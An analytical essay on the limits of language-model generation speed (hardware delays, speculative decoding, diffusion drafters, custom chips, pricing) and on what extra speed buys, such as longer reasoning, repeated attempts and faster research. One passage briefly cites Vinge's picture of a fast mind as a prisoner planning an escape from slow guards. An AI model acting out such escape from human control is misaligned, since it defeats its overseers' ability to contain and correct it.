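Erdil's full model adds several delays that the simple formula leaves out. Starting an operation on the chip takes about 4 microseconds, and starting an exchange between chips takes about 6.8 microseconds. Llama 3 70B incurs both delays 320 times per pass, which adds up to 3.5 milliseconds. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model could not make more than about 290 passes a second.

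The table gives his maximum speeds on H100s, followed by the speeds he expects providers to choose once cost matters. All these speeds assume speculative decoding. The entry for GPT-4 is based on an unofficial account of its design.

| Model | Maximum tokens a second | Chips at the maximum | Economical tokens a second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 125 | 128 | $0.54 |
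| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 106 | 460 | 61 | $4.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 |

The last gains in speed are expensive. DeepSeek-V3 reaches 215 tokens a second when 14 chips serve a single user, at about $36 per million tokens. That is 33 times the price of the economical setup for less than twice the speed.

Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) calculated much higher ceilings in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelling chips similar to the company's newer Blackwell generation. Without speculative decoding, their limits for Llama 3.1 405B were 86 tokens a second on eight chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128.

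Davies and colleagues' estimate differs from Erdil's mostly because of the time each allows for chips to exchange results. Davies and colleagues count three exchanges in each of the model's 126 layers, at 1.5 microseconds each, or 0.57 milliseconds per token. Erdil counts four steps per layer, at 10.8 microseconds or more each, which take at least 5.4 milliseconds per token. His figures are for Nvidia's standard software in 2024. Davies and colleagues use delays that other fast, specialised links have achieved and leave out software overhead, so their estimate is closer to what very careful engineering might reach.

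GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast and Xiaomi's UltraSpeed both run on graphics processors, so if their advertised speeds are right, engineers have removed a good part of these delays. Better chips alone would probably not explain those speeds, because Erdil found that each new generation from Nvidia had raised speed at a given cost by only about 25%.

### Drafting tokens and checking them

A model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one, because it reads its parameters once and applies them to every position, much as in prefill. Speculative decoding exploits this. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, gave a procedure that speeds up the large model without changing the probability of any output:

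1. A small model drafts a few tokens, one after another, and records the probability *q* that it gave each one.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass and computes its own probability *p* for each token.
3. Starting with the first token, the system keeps the token if *p* is at least as large as *q*. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*.
4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model rated as more likely than the small one did, in proportion to the difference.
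5. If the system keeps the whole draft, the large model's pass supplies one extra token.

Suppose the small model proposes "river" 50% of the time, while the large model would write it 40% of the time. The system keeps 80% of those proposals, so "river" appears in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of outputs, the same as with the large model alone. Replacements for rejected proposals don't add to this total, because the system draws them only from tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does.

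If each token has an 80% chance of acceptance and the small model drafts five at a time, the expected number of tokens per pass is:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ = (1 − 0.8⁶) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 3.69

The stream would run 3.69 times as fast if drafting took no time. If each draft token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the speedup falls to 2.95 times. Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of two to three times on a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Each additional draft token helps less than the one before, because at an 80% acceptance rate even an endless draft yields only five tokens per pass on average.

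Erdil's formula leaves out the extra token from step 5, so it gives 3.36 tokens in the same case. He finds that speculation doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost. For Llama 3 70B he reports a 66% gain, but the speeds he lists, 69 and 95 tokens a second, differ by only 38%.

Speculation uses more arithmetic because the large model also checks tokens that the system then throws away. In the example, it processes six positions to get 3.69 tokens, or 1.63 times the usual work. This adds almost no time while the multipliers are idle, but a busy provider already fills them with other people's requests. *DScale* (2026) profiled a system on an A100 that served 16 requests at once and checked 16 positions for each, or 256 in total. Checking took 83% of the chip's working time. The total exceeded the A100's critical batch size of about 150, so the extra checks slowed the system down.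 Speculative decoding is therefore most useful to a provider that has already decided to serve few people at high speed.

The small model also takes time to draft, because it writes one token after another. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) replaced that model with a small diffusion model that fills in a block of tokens in one pass. This drafter uses the large model's internal results, which already contain some information about later tokens. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 8 billion parameters produced 7.9 tokens per cycle and ran 6.1 times as fast.

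The paper's abstract reports a speedup of "over 6×" for a range of tasks, but this was close to the best result. On five other tests, the same model's speedup was between 4.7× and 5.6×. On the hardest mathematics test, it fell to 3.6× when the model chose its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do.

Xiaomi uses DFlash in its UltraSpeed mode, which makes its speed claim easier to believe. If each pass yields five tokens, generating 1,000 tokens a second takes 200 passes a second, so each pass can take up to 5 milliseconds.

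### Writing by diffusion

An ordinary model's delay grows in proportion to the length of its reply (*Optimus*, 2026). A diffusion model can skip the drafting and checking and write the final text itself, many tokens at a time. If it fills a block of 32 blanks in eight passes, it averages four tokens per pass.

When a diffusion model chooses several tokens in the same pass, it can't base any of them on the others. A model that is equally likely to write "New York" or "Los Angeles" may therefore write "New Angeles". Using more passes reduces these errors but also the speed. According to Chen and colleagues, open diffusion models generally write worse than ordinary ones and often need so many passes that they lose much of their speed advantage. They don't have this problem as drafters, since the large model catches their mistakes.

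Early diffusion models also had to fix the length of a reply in advance and could not easily reuse stored results from earlier text. Newer ones write one block after another, which mostly solves these problems but brings back some of the waiting, because each block depends on the ones before it.

### Reading fewer bytes

Developers can reduce the time spent reading parameters from memory by using only part of the model for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Qwen3-Coder, for example, uses 35 billion of its 480 billion parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter, an H100's memory bandwidth would allow one pass every 11 milliseconds instead of every 145.

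All 480 gigabytes still have to fit in memory, which takes at least six H100s. Batching also reduces the saving, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single request reads about 3% of the experts. By Erdil's formula, a batch of 32 requests reads 64% of them and a batch of 100 reads 96%. In a large batch, using few experts per token still saves arithmetic but almost no reading, so the gap between a fast service and a cheap one is wider than for a model that always uses all its parameters.

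Davies and colleagues seem to have missed part of this saving. Their 52 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips is roughly the speed expected if the chips read all 671 billion parameters for each token, including experts that a single stream would not use. The real maximum speed for one stream on this model is therefore probably higher than their figures.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits also reduces how much data the chip must read for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that going from 16 bits to 4 raises a single chip's speed limit fourfold, about as much as two generations of Nvidia hardware did. On a phone, a model with 8 billion 4-bit parameters can reach only about 19 tokens a second, because the phone's memory supplies 77 gigabytes a second.

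Smaller parameters give a much smaller speedup when a model runs across many chips. In Erdil's economical setups, Llama 3 70B runs at 83 tokens a second with 16-bit parameters, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit. The chips spend much of the time exchanging results, and smaller parameters don't make those exchanges faster. But the cost per million tokens falls from 70 cents to 23, because the 4-bit model needs four chips instead of 13. Rounding the parameters also changes the model's answers and may make them worse.

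### Removing the pauses

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Normally the system starts hundreds of kernels for each token, and the chip does nothing useful while each one starts. These pauses hardly matter at 50 tokens a second. But at 1,000 passes a second, each pass has only one millisecond, and 250 starts of 4 microseconds each would use all of it.

Xiaomi and the software team TileRT say they avoid most of these pauses by keeping one program running on the chips continuously. This needs no new hardware and does not affect the model's answers. But specialists have to tune such a program to a particular model and chip, and redo much of that work when either changes.

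AI may be making that work easier. OpenAI executives quoted by Harris say the company used its internal models to optimise the software behind GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast. They don't say how much of the speedup came from this, and Nvidia published the quotes to promote its chips.

### Keeping the model on the chip

Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which keeps the parameters next to the circuits that use them and avoids slow reads from external memory. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) reports that the chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and holds 44 gigabytes of memory. Er explains that when a model is too large for one wafer, its layers run on successive wafers and each token passes through them in order.

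This takes a lot of silicon. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters needs 23 wafers, which have the area of about 1,300 H100s, even though 13 H100s have enough memory to hold the model. Different users' tokens can occupy different wafers at the same time, so the wafers don't sit idle, but a provider has to buy all 23 before it can serve anyone.

Davies and colleagues found that these designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective than ordinary chips when users want only modest speeds, and that some cannot hold very long prompts at all. The researchers work for Nvidia, which makes ordinary chips, so their conclusion suits their employer. But Nvidia has also begun to sell such designs. In March 2026 it unveiled a system built on technology from Groq, whose chips also keep the model in on-chip memory, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference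 Capabilities*.

Taalas builds a model into each chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch parameters. Taalas says its first chip, the HC1, has an area of 815 square millimetres and 53 billion transistors. The company measured the claimed 17,000 tokens a second in its own laboratory, and heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for the company, confirms that the public demonstration is extremely fast and that the low precision, only 3 to 6 bits per parameter, clearly makes the answers worse.

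The chip can run only one model. Customers can change how much text the model takes in and add small trained adjustments, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), but a new model needs a new chip. Making one takes about two months, according to the Russian report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 after eleven weeks, so a chip started on Astra's release day would have run the latest version for only about three weeks. Chips like this suit models that customers will want for years, such as one that transcribes speech or sorts email.

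The chip maker AMD evidently sees a market for them. It completed its purchase of Taalas in November for up to $2.9 billion, nearly half of which depends on later conditions. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its graphics processors but has not said when products will appear.

### Long contexts

For every token in a prompt or reply, the model stores intermediate results that it reads again whenever it writes a new token. This store is called the KV cache. Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, it reads 36 gigabytes of cache and 244 gigabytes of parameters for each new token.

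Batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache that must be read per user, because each user has a different text. With seven or more such requests in a batch, Mistral Large 2 takes longer to read the caches than the parameters. Erdil calculates that reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, however many users share the machine.

A long context slows a single stream very little if the model runs on enough chips. In Davies and colleagues' model, lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 reduces the top speed of Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips from 776 tokens a second to 743, but the maximum total output for all users falls from 337,000 tokens a second to 16,000. A long context therefore mainly makes tokens more expensive, and a provider that wants to keep the price down has to give each user a slower stream. Providers will often face this choice with agents, which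 accumulate long records of files and tool results as they work.

Developers can shrink the cache by redesigning the model. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's figure, but it does several times as much arithmetic on the cache. That arithmetic can become the main limit on speed at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

### How far speed could still rise

Davies and colleagues think faster memory could let large models produce 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second, even with long contexts. They conclude that to reach 10,000, developers will need smaller models, shorter contexts or ways to produce more tokens in parallel. Taalas' chip, which runs a small model, is consistent with this.

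The main obstacle for a large model is the number of steps that have to happen in order. If a model has 100 layers and its chips exchange results three times per layer, each pass needs 300 exchanges. At 1.5 microseconds each, they take 450 microseconds, which limits the model to about 2,200 passes a second even if reading and arithmetic take no time. Davies and colleagues assume that groups of fewer than 16 chips can exchange results in 0.2 microseconds, which would raise the limit to nearly 17,000.

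Most of these delays come from switching, queuing and adding up results, which engineers can still improve. The speed of light is not the cause, since light travels 60 metres in 0.2 microseconds and the chips could all fit in one cabinet. Heat is a harder limit, because packing chips closer together and running them faster produces more heat in less space. Gwern's estimate of 10 milliseconds for a program therefore assumes heavy cooling, and it also assumes a model with most of its layers removed.

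By Steinhardt's lower figure, a mind at 10,000 times human speed would need 83,000 tokens a second. If speculative decoding supplied five tokens per pass, each pass could take 60 microseconds. The 300 exchanges, at 0.2 microseconds each, would take all 60, leaving no time for the rest of the pass. Yudkowsky and Soares' speedup therefore looks out of reach for a model built like today's largest ones, even on very good hardware. It might be possible with far fewer layers, or with a design that does much more work per step, but nobody has shown that such a model could be as capable.

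A few thousand tokens a second from a large model looks much more achievable. If a model made 1,000 passes a second and got three to five tokens from each, it would write 3,000 to 5,000 tokens a second, roughly 60 to 90 times GPT-6 Astra's standard speed. No one has yet demonstrated this combination for a leading model.

### Who will pay for speed

Erdil assumes that customers choose the service with the highest value of:

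(tokens per second)^α ÷ price per token

The exponent α measures how much customers care about speed. Prices and speeds in 2024 fitted an exponent of about 3, although Erdil used 4 for the economical speeds in the table above. With an exponent of 3, a customer would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed.

Newer prices suggest that customers differ a lot in how much they value speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 offered 2.5 times the speed for six times the price, which is worth buying for customers whose exponent is above about 2. If everyone's exponent were 3, fast mode would be worth nearly 16 times the standard price, and nobody would choose standard service. Yet OpenAI sells a slower service at half price to customers who care very little about speed. The exponent of 3 probably reflected a time when many services were still slow enough to keep users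 waiting.

Speed matters most when someone is waiting for the result or when the next step can't begin without it. Er expects customers to use Ultrafast for website failures and cyberattacks, and to keep using the standard service for routine jobs that can run in parallel. Programmers who work alongside an agent are also likely customers. Someone who only wants to read the answer gains little from the extra speed.

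Fast service will probably remain expensive for the largest models, because each fast stream uses hardware that could otherwise serve many slower ones. The expense rises most steeply near the top speed. In Davies and colleagues' model of Llama 3 70B, cutting a user's speed from 2,059 tokens a second to 1,913 yields nearly 30 times as many tokens from the same electricity. Few customers would pay 30 times as much for 8% more speed, so commercial services are likely to run somewhat slower than the hardware allows.

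### The missing measurement

An advertised speed combines two quantities:

tokens per second = passes per second × tokens accepted per pass

The speed of a single stream is the number of passes per second times the number of tokens per pass. Passes per second depend on memory, links between chips and the number of layers, while tokens per pass depend on how predictable the text is. OpenAI publishes neither figure for its Ultrafast modes, and an outside tester who times the output can measure only the overall speed.

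To find out how far serial speed can go, an independent tester would have to time a model of known size, with at least a trillion parameters, while it serves a single user. The test should measure passes per second without speculative decoding and, with it, the tokens accepted per pass on ordinary prose, code and difficult reasoning. It should cover short prompts and prompts of 100,000 tokens, and check that the fast version's answers are as good as the slower version's. Xiaomi has published the parameters of the 4-bit version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so a laboratory with a suitable eight-processor server could already do much of this.

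If the model makes only about 200 passes a second, most of its speed comes from drafting, or guessing predictable text, and it may slow down on the hard problems where speed would be most valuable. If it makes close to 1,000, drafting could make it several times faster still.

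## What extra speed can be exchanged for

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge evidently thought the answer was no. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and expected "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different.

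Vinge still considered a fast human-like mind dangerous. He compared it to a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. The prisoner can spend a year planning an escape while the guards experience about 32 seconds. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually get out.

The dog and the prisoner differ in whether they could do the job at all, given enough time. If a mind would need ten years to solve a problem, running it 3,650 times faster produces the solution in a day. Speed doesn't help a mind that would never solve the problem. It is often hard to tell which case applies to a language model. The owner of a fast model can let it reason for longer, have it try the same problem many times, or use it in place of several slower copies. Each of these works well on some problems and badly on others.

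### Longer reasoning

A faster model can reason for longer in the same time, which often improves its answers. GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points more on Artificial Analysis' index at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, but takes 19.2 minutes per task instead of 3.1. If its Ultrafast mode really runs at 8 times the standard speed, the highest setting would take 2.4 minutes per task, less than the lowest setting takes at standard speed.

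But the gains shrink as the reasoning gets longer, and more reasoning might never bring Astra up to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites repeated findings that, on some tasks, accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then declines. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time in its best group, which was of middling length, but only 44% of the time in the longest group. For a newer model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy was only a few percentage points lower in the longest group than in the best one.

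Models write most on the problems that are hardest for them, so this comparison does not show that long reasoning causes mistakes. A student who spends an hour on an exam question probably gets it wrong more often than one who needs five minutes, but stopping the first student after five minutes would not help.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, dealt with this problem in two ways. They asked models to reason for more or less time on the same questions, and they let each model answer a question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. In some trivial questions, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then a few irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%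 with long reasoning. When the question contained five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest.

In the reasoning that led to wrong answers, the models tried to use every number in the question, and they briefly considered the simple answer before going back to the distractions. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, they often applied the puzzle's solution.

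Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades mostly corrected this. The researchers had to write new tasks to find such effects, because the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier than the other two on the fruit questions when the researchers controlled how long it reasoned.

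Longer reasoning can also make models worse at recognising when a question has no definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports that models correctly recognised such questions 77% of the time when they answered directly, but only 62% when told to reason at the greatest length. On questions that did have an answer, the length of reasoning made almost no difference. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe, and found that more reasoning effort brought little or no improvement there either.

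Models often reach the right answer and then keep reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models, interrupting their reasoning at many stages to ask for an answer. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy then fell by 5.6 to 13.4 points, depending on the model. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found the same pattern.

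These losses are hard to avoid, because the researchers found the best stopping point by checking the answers, which a model working on a new problem cannot do. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements also makes the peak look somewhat higher than it is. The six models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may waste less.

Asking a model to go back over its work is also less useful than it sounds. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews evidence that revising an earlier answer often works no better than starting afresh, because models tend to repeat what they wrote before. In an October 2026 test in simulated phone and web apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 49% of tasks when it worked straight through and 34% when it stopped to review its work every two steps.

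### Repeated attempts

Instead of thinking for longer, a model can start again from the beginning. If each attempt has a chance *q* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, because 0.95¹⁴ is 0.49. It needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance. If *q* is 0.5%, it needs 139 attempts for an even chance. If *q* is zero, as with Vinge's dog, the chance is zero for any number of attempts.

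For independent attempts, running a model faster is exactly equivalent to running more copies of it. One model running 14 times as fast can make 14 attempts in a row in the time 14 ordinary copies take to make one each.

An average success rate can be misleading about what repeated attempts will achieve. For a set of problems, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies 1 − (1 − q)^k to each problem and then averages the results. Suppose a model solves 5% of the problems in a test on the first attempt. If it has a 5% chance on every problem, 14 attempts will solve about half of them. If it always solves the same 5% and never solves the rest, 14 attempts will still solve only 5%.

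The formula also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody knows which one. Someone has to pick out the right answer, and the method often fails at this step. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples eventually passed 95%. But choosing an answer by voting or by scoring with another model stopped improving before 100 samples. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar gap on a set of hard geometry problems. Doubling the number of samples from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with a correct answer among them from 60% to 69%, while the accuracy of the chosen answer stayed at about 38%.

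How often the chosen answer is right depends on how often the check accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and the check accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones. The first answer to pass is right only 51% of the time, no matter how many attempts the model makes. If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers, the figure rises to 84%, and at 0.1% it rises to 98%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that such false positives limit the accuracy of repeated attempts at programming, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

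In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing among programs written by the same model. Five cheap models, each given 100 programming problems and one attempt per problem, succeeded in 419 of 500 attempts. When each model wrote three programs per problem and then judged which was best, the total fell to 376, mainly because the judging step often failed to return a usable choice. A simple rule that kept the program passing the most example tests raised the total to 453, and cost less because it needed no judge.

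Yang and colleagues also tested whether extra attempts let a cheap model match a better one, Claude Opus 5.5, which answered once. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five. With extra attempts, Flash wrote three answers to each mathematics or programming problem and four plans for each of the other tasks, then judged which was best.

| Task | Flash, one attempt | Flash, several candidates and a judge | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt |
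|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| Programming | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Tasks in apps | 49% | 51% | 93% |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 10% | 10% | 43% |

The extra attempts closed just over half the gap in mathematics, but cost 18 cents per problem, compared with 10 cents for a single Opus answer. The cheap model was already better in programming. The extra attempts made almost no difference on the app and terminal tasks, where a model's actions change its surroundings and some, such as sending a message, can't be undone. Flash could therefore carry out only one of its four plans. Yang and colleagues tried only a few candidates per task, so hundreds of attempts might close more of the gap where mistakes can be undone.

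### Attempts at open problems in mathematics

Mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean suit repeated attempts well because a computer can check every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 unsolved questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. A separate program then rechecks the whole proof and confirms that it answers the original question, so false positives should be extremely rare.

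Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different software setups around the model. Across all attempts, including the first ones, Astra solved five problems.

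| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The rest | 0 of 172 | – |

Success was very uneven, as in the example of the model that always solves one problem in twenty. Astra solved two problems every time and never solved most of the others. If each of the 172 failed attempts had had a 5% chance of success, eight or nine would have succeeded on average, and the chance of all of them failing would have been about 1 in 7,000. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would not be surprising for all of them to fail. The attempts cost over $1,000 each on average, so at a 1% success rate, an even chance of solving a single problem would take 69 attempts and roughly $80,000.

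The three extra problems probably needed longer attempts as well as more of them. Every successful attempt at problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the original $300 budget, so repeating $300 attempts might never have solved them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, though, because Epoch AI also changed the software, and the agent could hand work to other copies of the model.

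An attempt can contain the right idea and still fail, because the model also has to write the proof in Lean. OpenAI's model settled another Erdős question earlier in the year with an ordinary proof of 18 pages. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's library did not yet contain a result that the proof relied on.

AI was able to solve at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. We can't tell from the count whether OpenAI had a better model or made far more attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, "Successes are announced and failures are not," and complain that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what those attempts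 cost.

### Two hours against thirty-two

In 2024, fast models compared best with people on short deadlines. That November METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, which compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster or training a better small model. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. At eight hours the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

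The agents could write and test a solution many times faster than a person, so in two hours they had tried many ideas while the experts were still learning how the task worked. After that the agents improved slowly. They generally did best when METR divided a long time budget into shorter runs and kept the best result. Extra time therefore mostly gave them more attempts, while the experts used it to build on what they had learned.

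Agents have since become much better at using long periods of time. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions in Epoch AI's official run took 15 and 16 hours of working time, and OpenAI now describes its leading models as able to work for "hours, days or weeks" without help. The 2024 finding that people overtook agents somewhere between two and eight hours is therefore out of date. However, the Erdős problems differ from RE-Bench in that no human competitors work to the same deadline. A proof can also be checked perfectly, while research engineers often have to decide for themselves whether a result is good.

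### A small fast model against a large slow one

OpenAI sells its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in a large, slow version and a smaller, faster one called Spark, which makes the trade-off between speed and ability easier to see. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that Spark runs at over 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips.

The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* uses OpenAI's figures to compare Spark with the larger model. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on changing real software, Spark was about as accurate as the larger model but took two to three minutes instead of 15 to 17. The larger model scored 56.8% on that test, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex*. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands, Spark scored 58.4% and the larger model 77.3%, so Spark failed nearly twice as many tasks.

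Spark was roughly six times as fast on SWE-Bench Pro, so it could make about six attempts while the larger model made one. On Terminal-Bench, two attempts might be enough to overtake the larger model. If Spark had a 58.4% chance of solving each task, and a perfect check picked out the successes, two attempts would solve 83% of the tasks. If it always solved the same 58.4%, more attempts would add nothing. The real figure for two attempts must be between 58.4% and 83%, but it can't be worked out from OpenAI's single scores.

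By default, Spark also makes small edits and does not run tests unless the user asks, so programmers may spend some of the time it saves checking its work. OpenAI estimated the task durations by adding up the time for reading, writing, tools and the network, rather than timing the tasks directly.

The Terminal-Bench result fits Matthew Barnett's guess that buyers would accept slower models for the hardest work. Spark's score on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that the smaller model is already good enough for plenty of other work.

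### Steps that depend on one another

Copies can replace speed only if they can work at the same time. In many jobs they can't, because each step needs the result of the one before. A programmer has to see the error message before fixing the error, and a mathematician who proves a lemma may learn from it which theorem to try next. Steps that depend on each other this way form a dependency chain. If a chain has 100 steps that each take an hour, a hundred copies still need 100 hours to finish it, while one worker at a hundred times the speed needs one hour.

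*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial, including many simulations of physical systems and decisions made in sequence. A simple example is a cellular automaton, a row of black or white cells in which a rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. Many machines can share the work of updating a long row, but for some rules nobody knows how to find the row's colours at step 1,000 without first working out the 999 steps before it. Computer scientists widely believe that no great shortcut exists for such problems, but they have not proved it.

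*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared parallel and serial work in language models, using the same total number of tokens for each. The task was simple, but the model had to carry out many steps without losing track. One version of Google's Gemma 3 reasoned before each step. Another gave many quick answers at each step and took a majority vote. Reasoning helped a great deal, while voting helped only slightly. However, earlier studies had found voting highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions.

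Serial time is valuable when each step produces something the next one needs, such as a test result, a proved lemma or an intermediate sum. The weak results for self-revision are consistent with this, because a model learns nothing new by rereading its own answer, so the extra steps don't build on one another.

### Duplicated research

Research is partly a dependency chain and partly a search that many people can share. Economists who model it, following work by Charles Jones in the 1990s, often assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them will pursue the same ideas at the same time. If we also let the researchers think faster, the rate becomes:

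rate of discovery ∝ speed × (number of researchers)^λ

The exponent λ is between 0 and 1. At 1 there is no duplication, and a hundred researchers do a hundred times as much as one. At 0.5 they do only ten times as much. A single researcher working a hundred times as fast still does a hundred times as much, because someone who works alone knows which ideas they have already tried.

| λ | 100 copies at normal speed | 10 copies at 10 times the speed | 1 copy at 100 times the speed |
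|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 56 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 18 | 100 |

All the options in a row involve the same amount of thinking but would rarely cost the same. By Steinhardt's rule for ordinary processors, an owner can replace 125 copies at 5 times human speed with one copy at 125 times, which does a fifth as much thinking in total. At λ = 0.5, the 125 copies count as 56 researchers and the single fast one as 125, so the swap is worth making. The two options are equal when λ is two-thirds.

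We can make the same comparison with prices. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. The same money buys six standard copies, which at λ = 0.5 count as 2.45, so the two options are nearly equal. A lab that thinks its researchers duplicate less work than that would do better to buy copies. At Xiaomi's trial price, three times the normal rate for about ten times the speed, speed would have been the better buy even with no duplication.

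The formula overstates the value of speed because it treats all of research as speeding up along with the thinking. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half the time waiting for experiments becomes only about twice as productive by thinking a hundred times faster. A hundred copies of the researcher are less limited by this waiting if they have a hundred laboratories. Where experiments take most of the time and equipment is plentiful, more copies can be worth more than faster thinking, even when λ is low.

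### Slow corporations

If faster researchers are not equivalent to more researchers, a year of work at an AI company is hard to compare with a year at one whose researchers are fast machines. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask the reader to imagine a company with far less time and fewer researchers than today's AI labs, but the same total amount of computing. If the reader expects this company to make much less progress than today's labs, then a company with far more researchers, all thinking much faster, should make much more.

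Suppose an ordinary lab has a year and enough chips for four large training runs, one after another. A slow lab has one week and 52 times as many chips. If training can be spread perfectly over the extra chips, the slow lab can also do four runs, each taking less than two days. But its researchers have only a day or two, instead of three months, to study each result and plan the next run, so most people would probably expect them to choose worse experiments. A third lab has the same time and chips as the ordinary lab, but its researchers think 50 times as fast, which gives them the equivalent of twelve and a half years between runs.

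Greenblatt and Lifland note that, conversely, a reader who thinks the slow lab would do about as well should expect little benefit from automated researchers.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the slow lab to the fast one. Losing most of the available time can do great harm even if gaining more would help little. A chef with five minutes cooks a much worse dinner than one with two hours, but a chef with two weeks may not cook a much better one. The fast lab still gets results from only four large runs, and its researchers may have little left to learn from each after the first few years of thinking about it.

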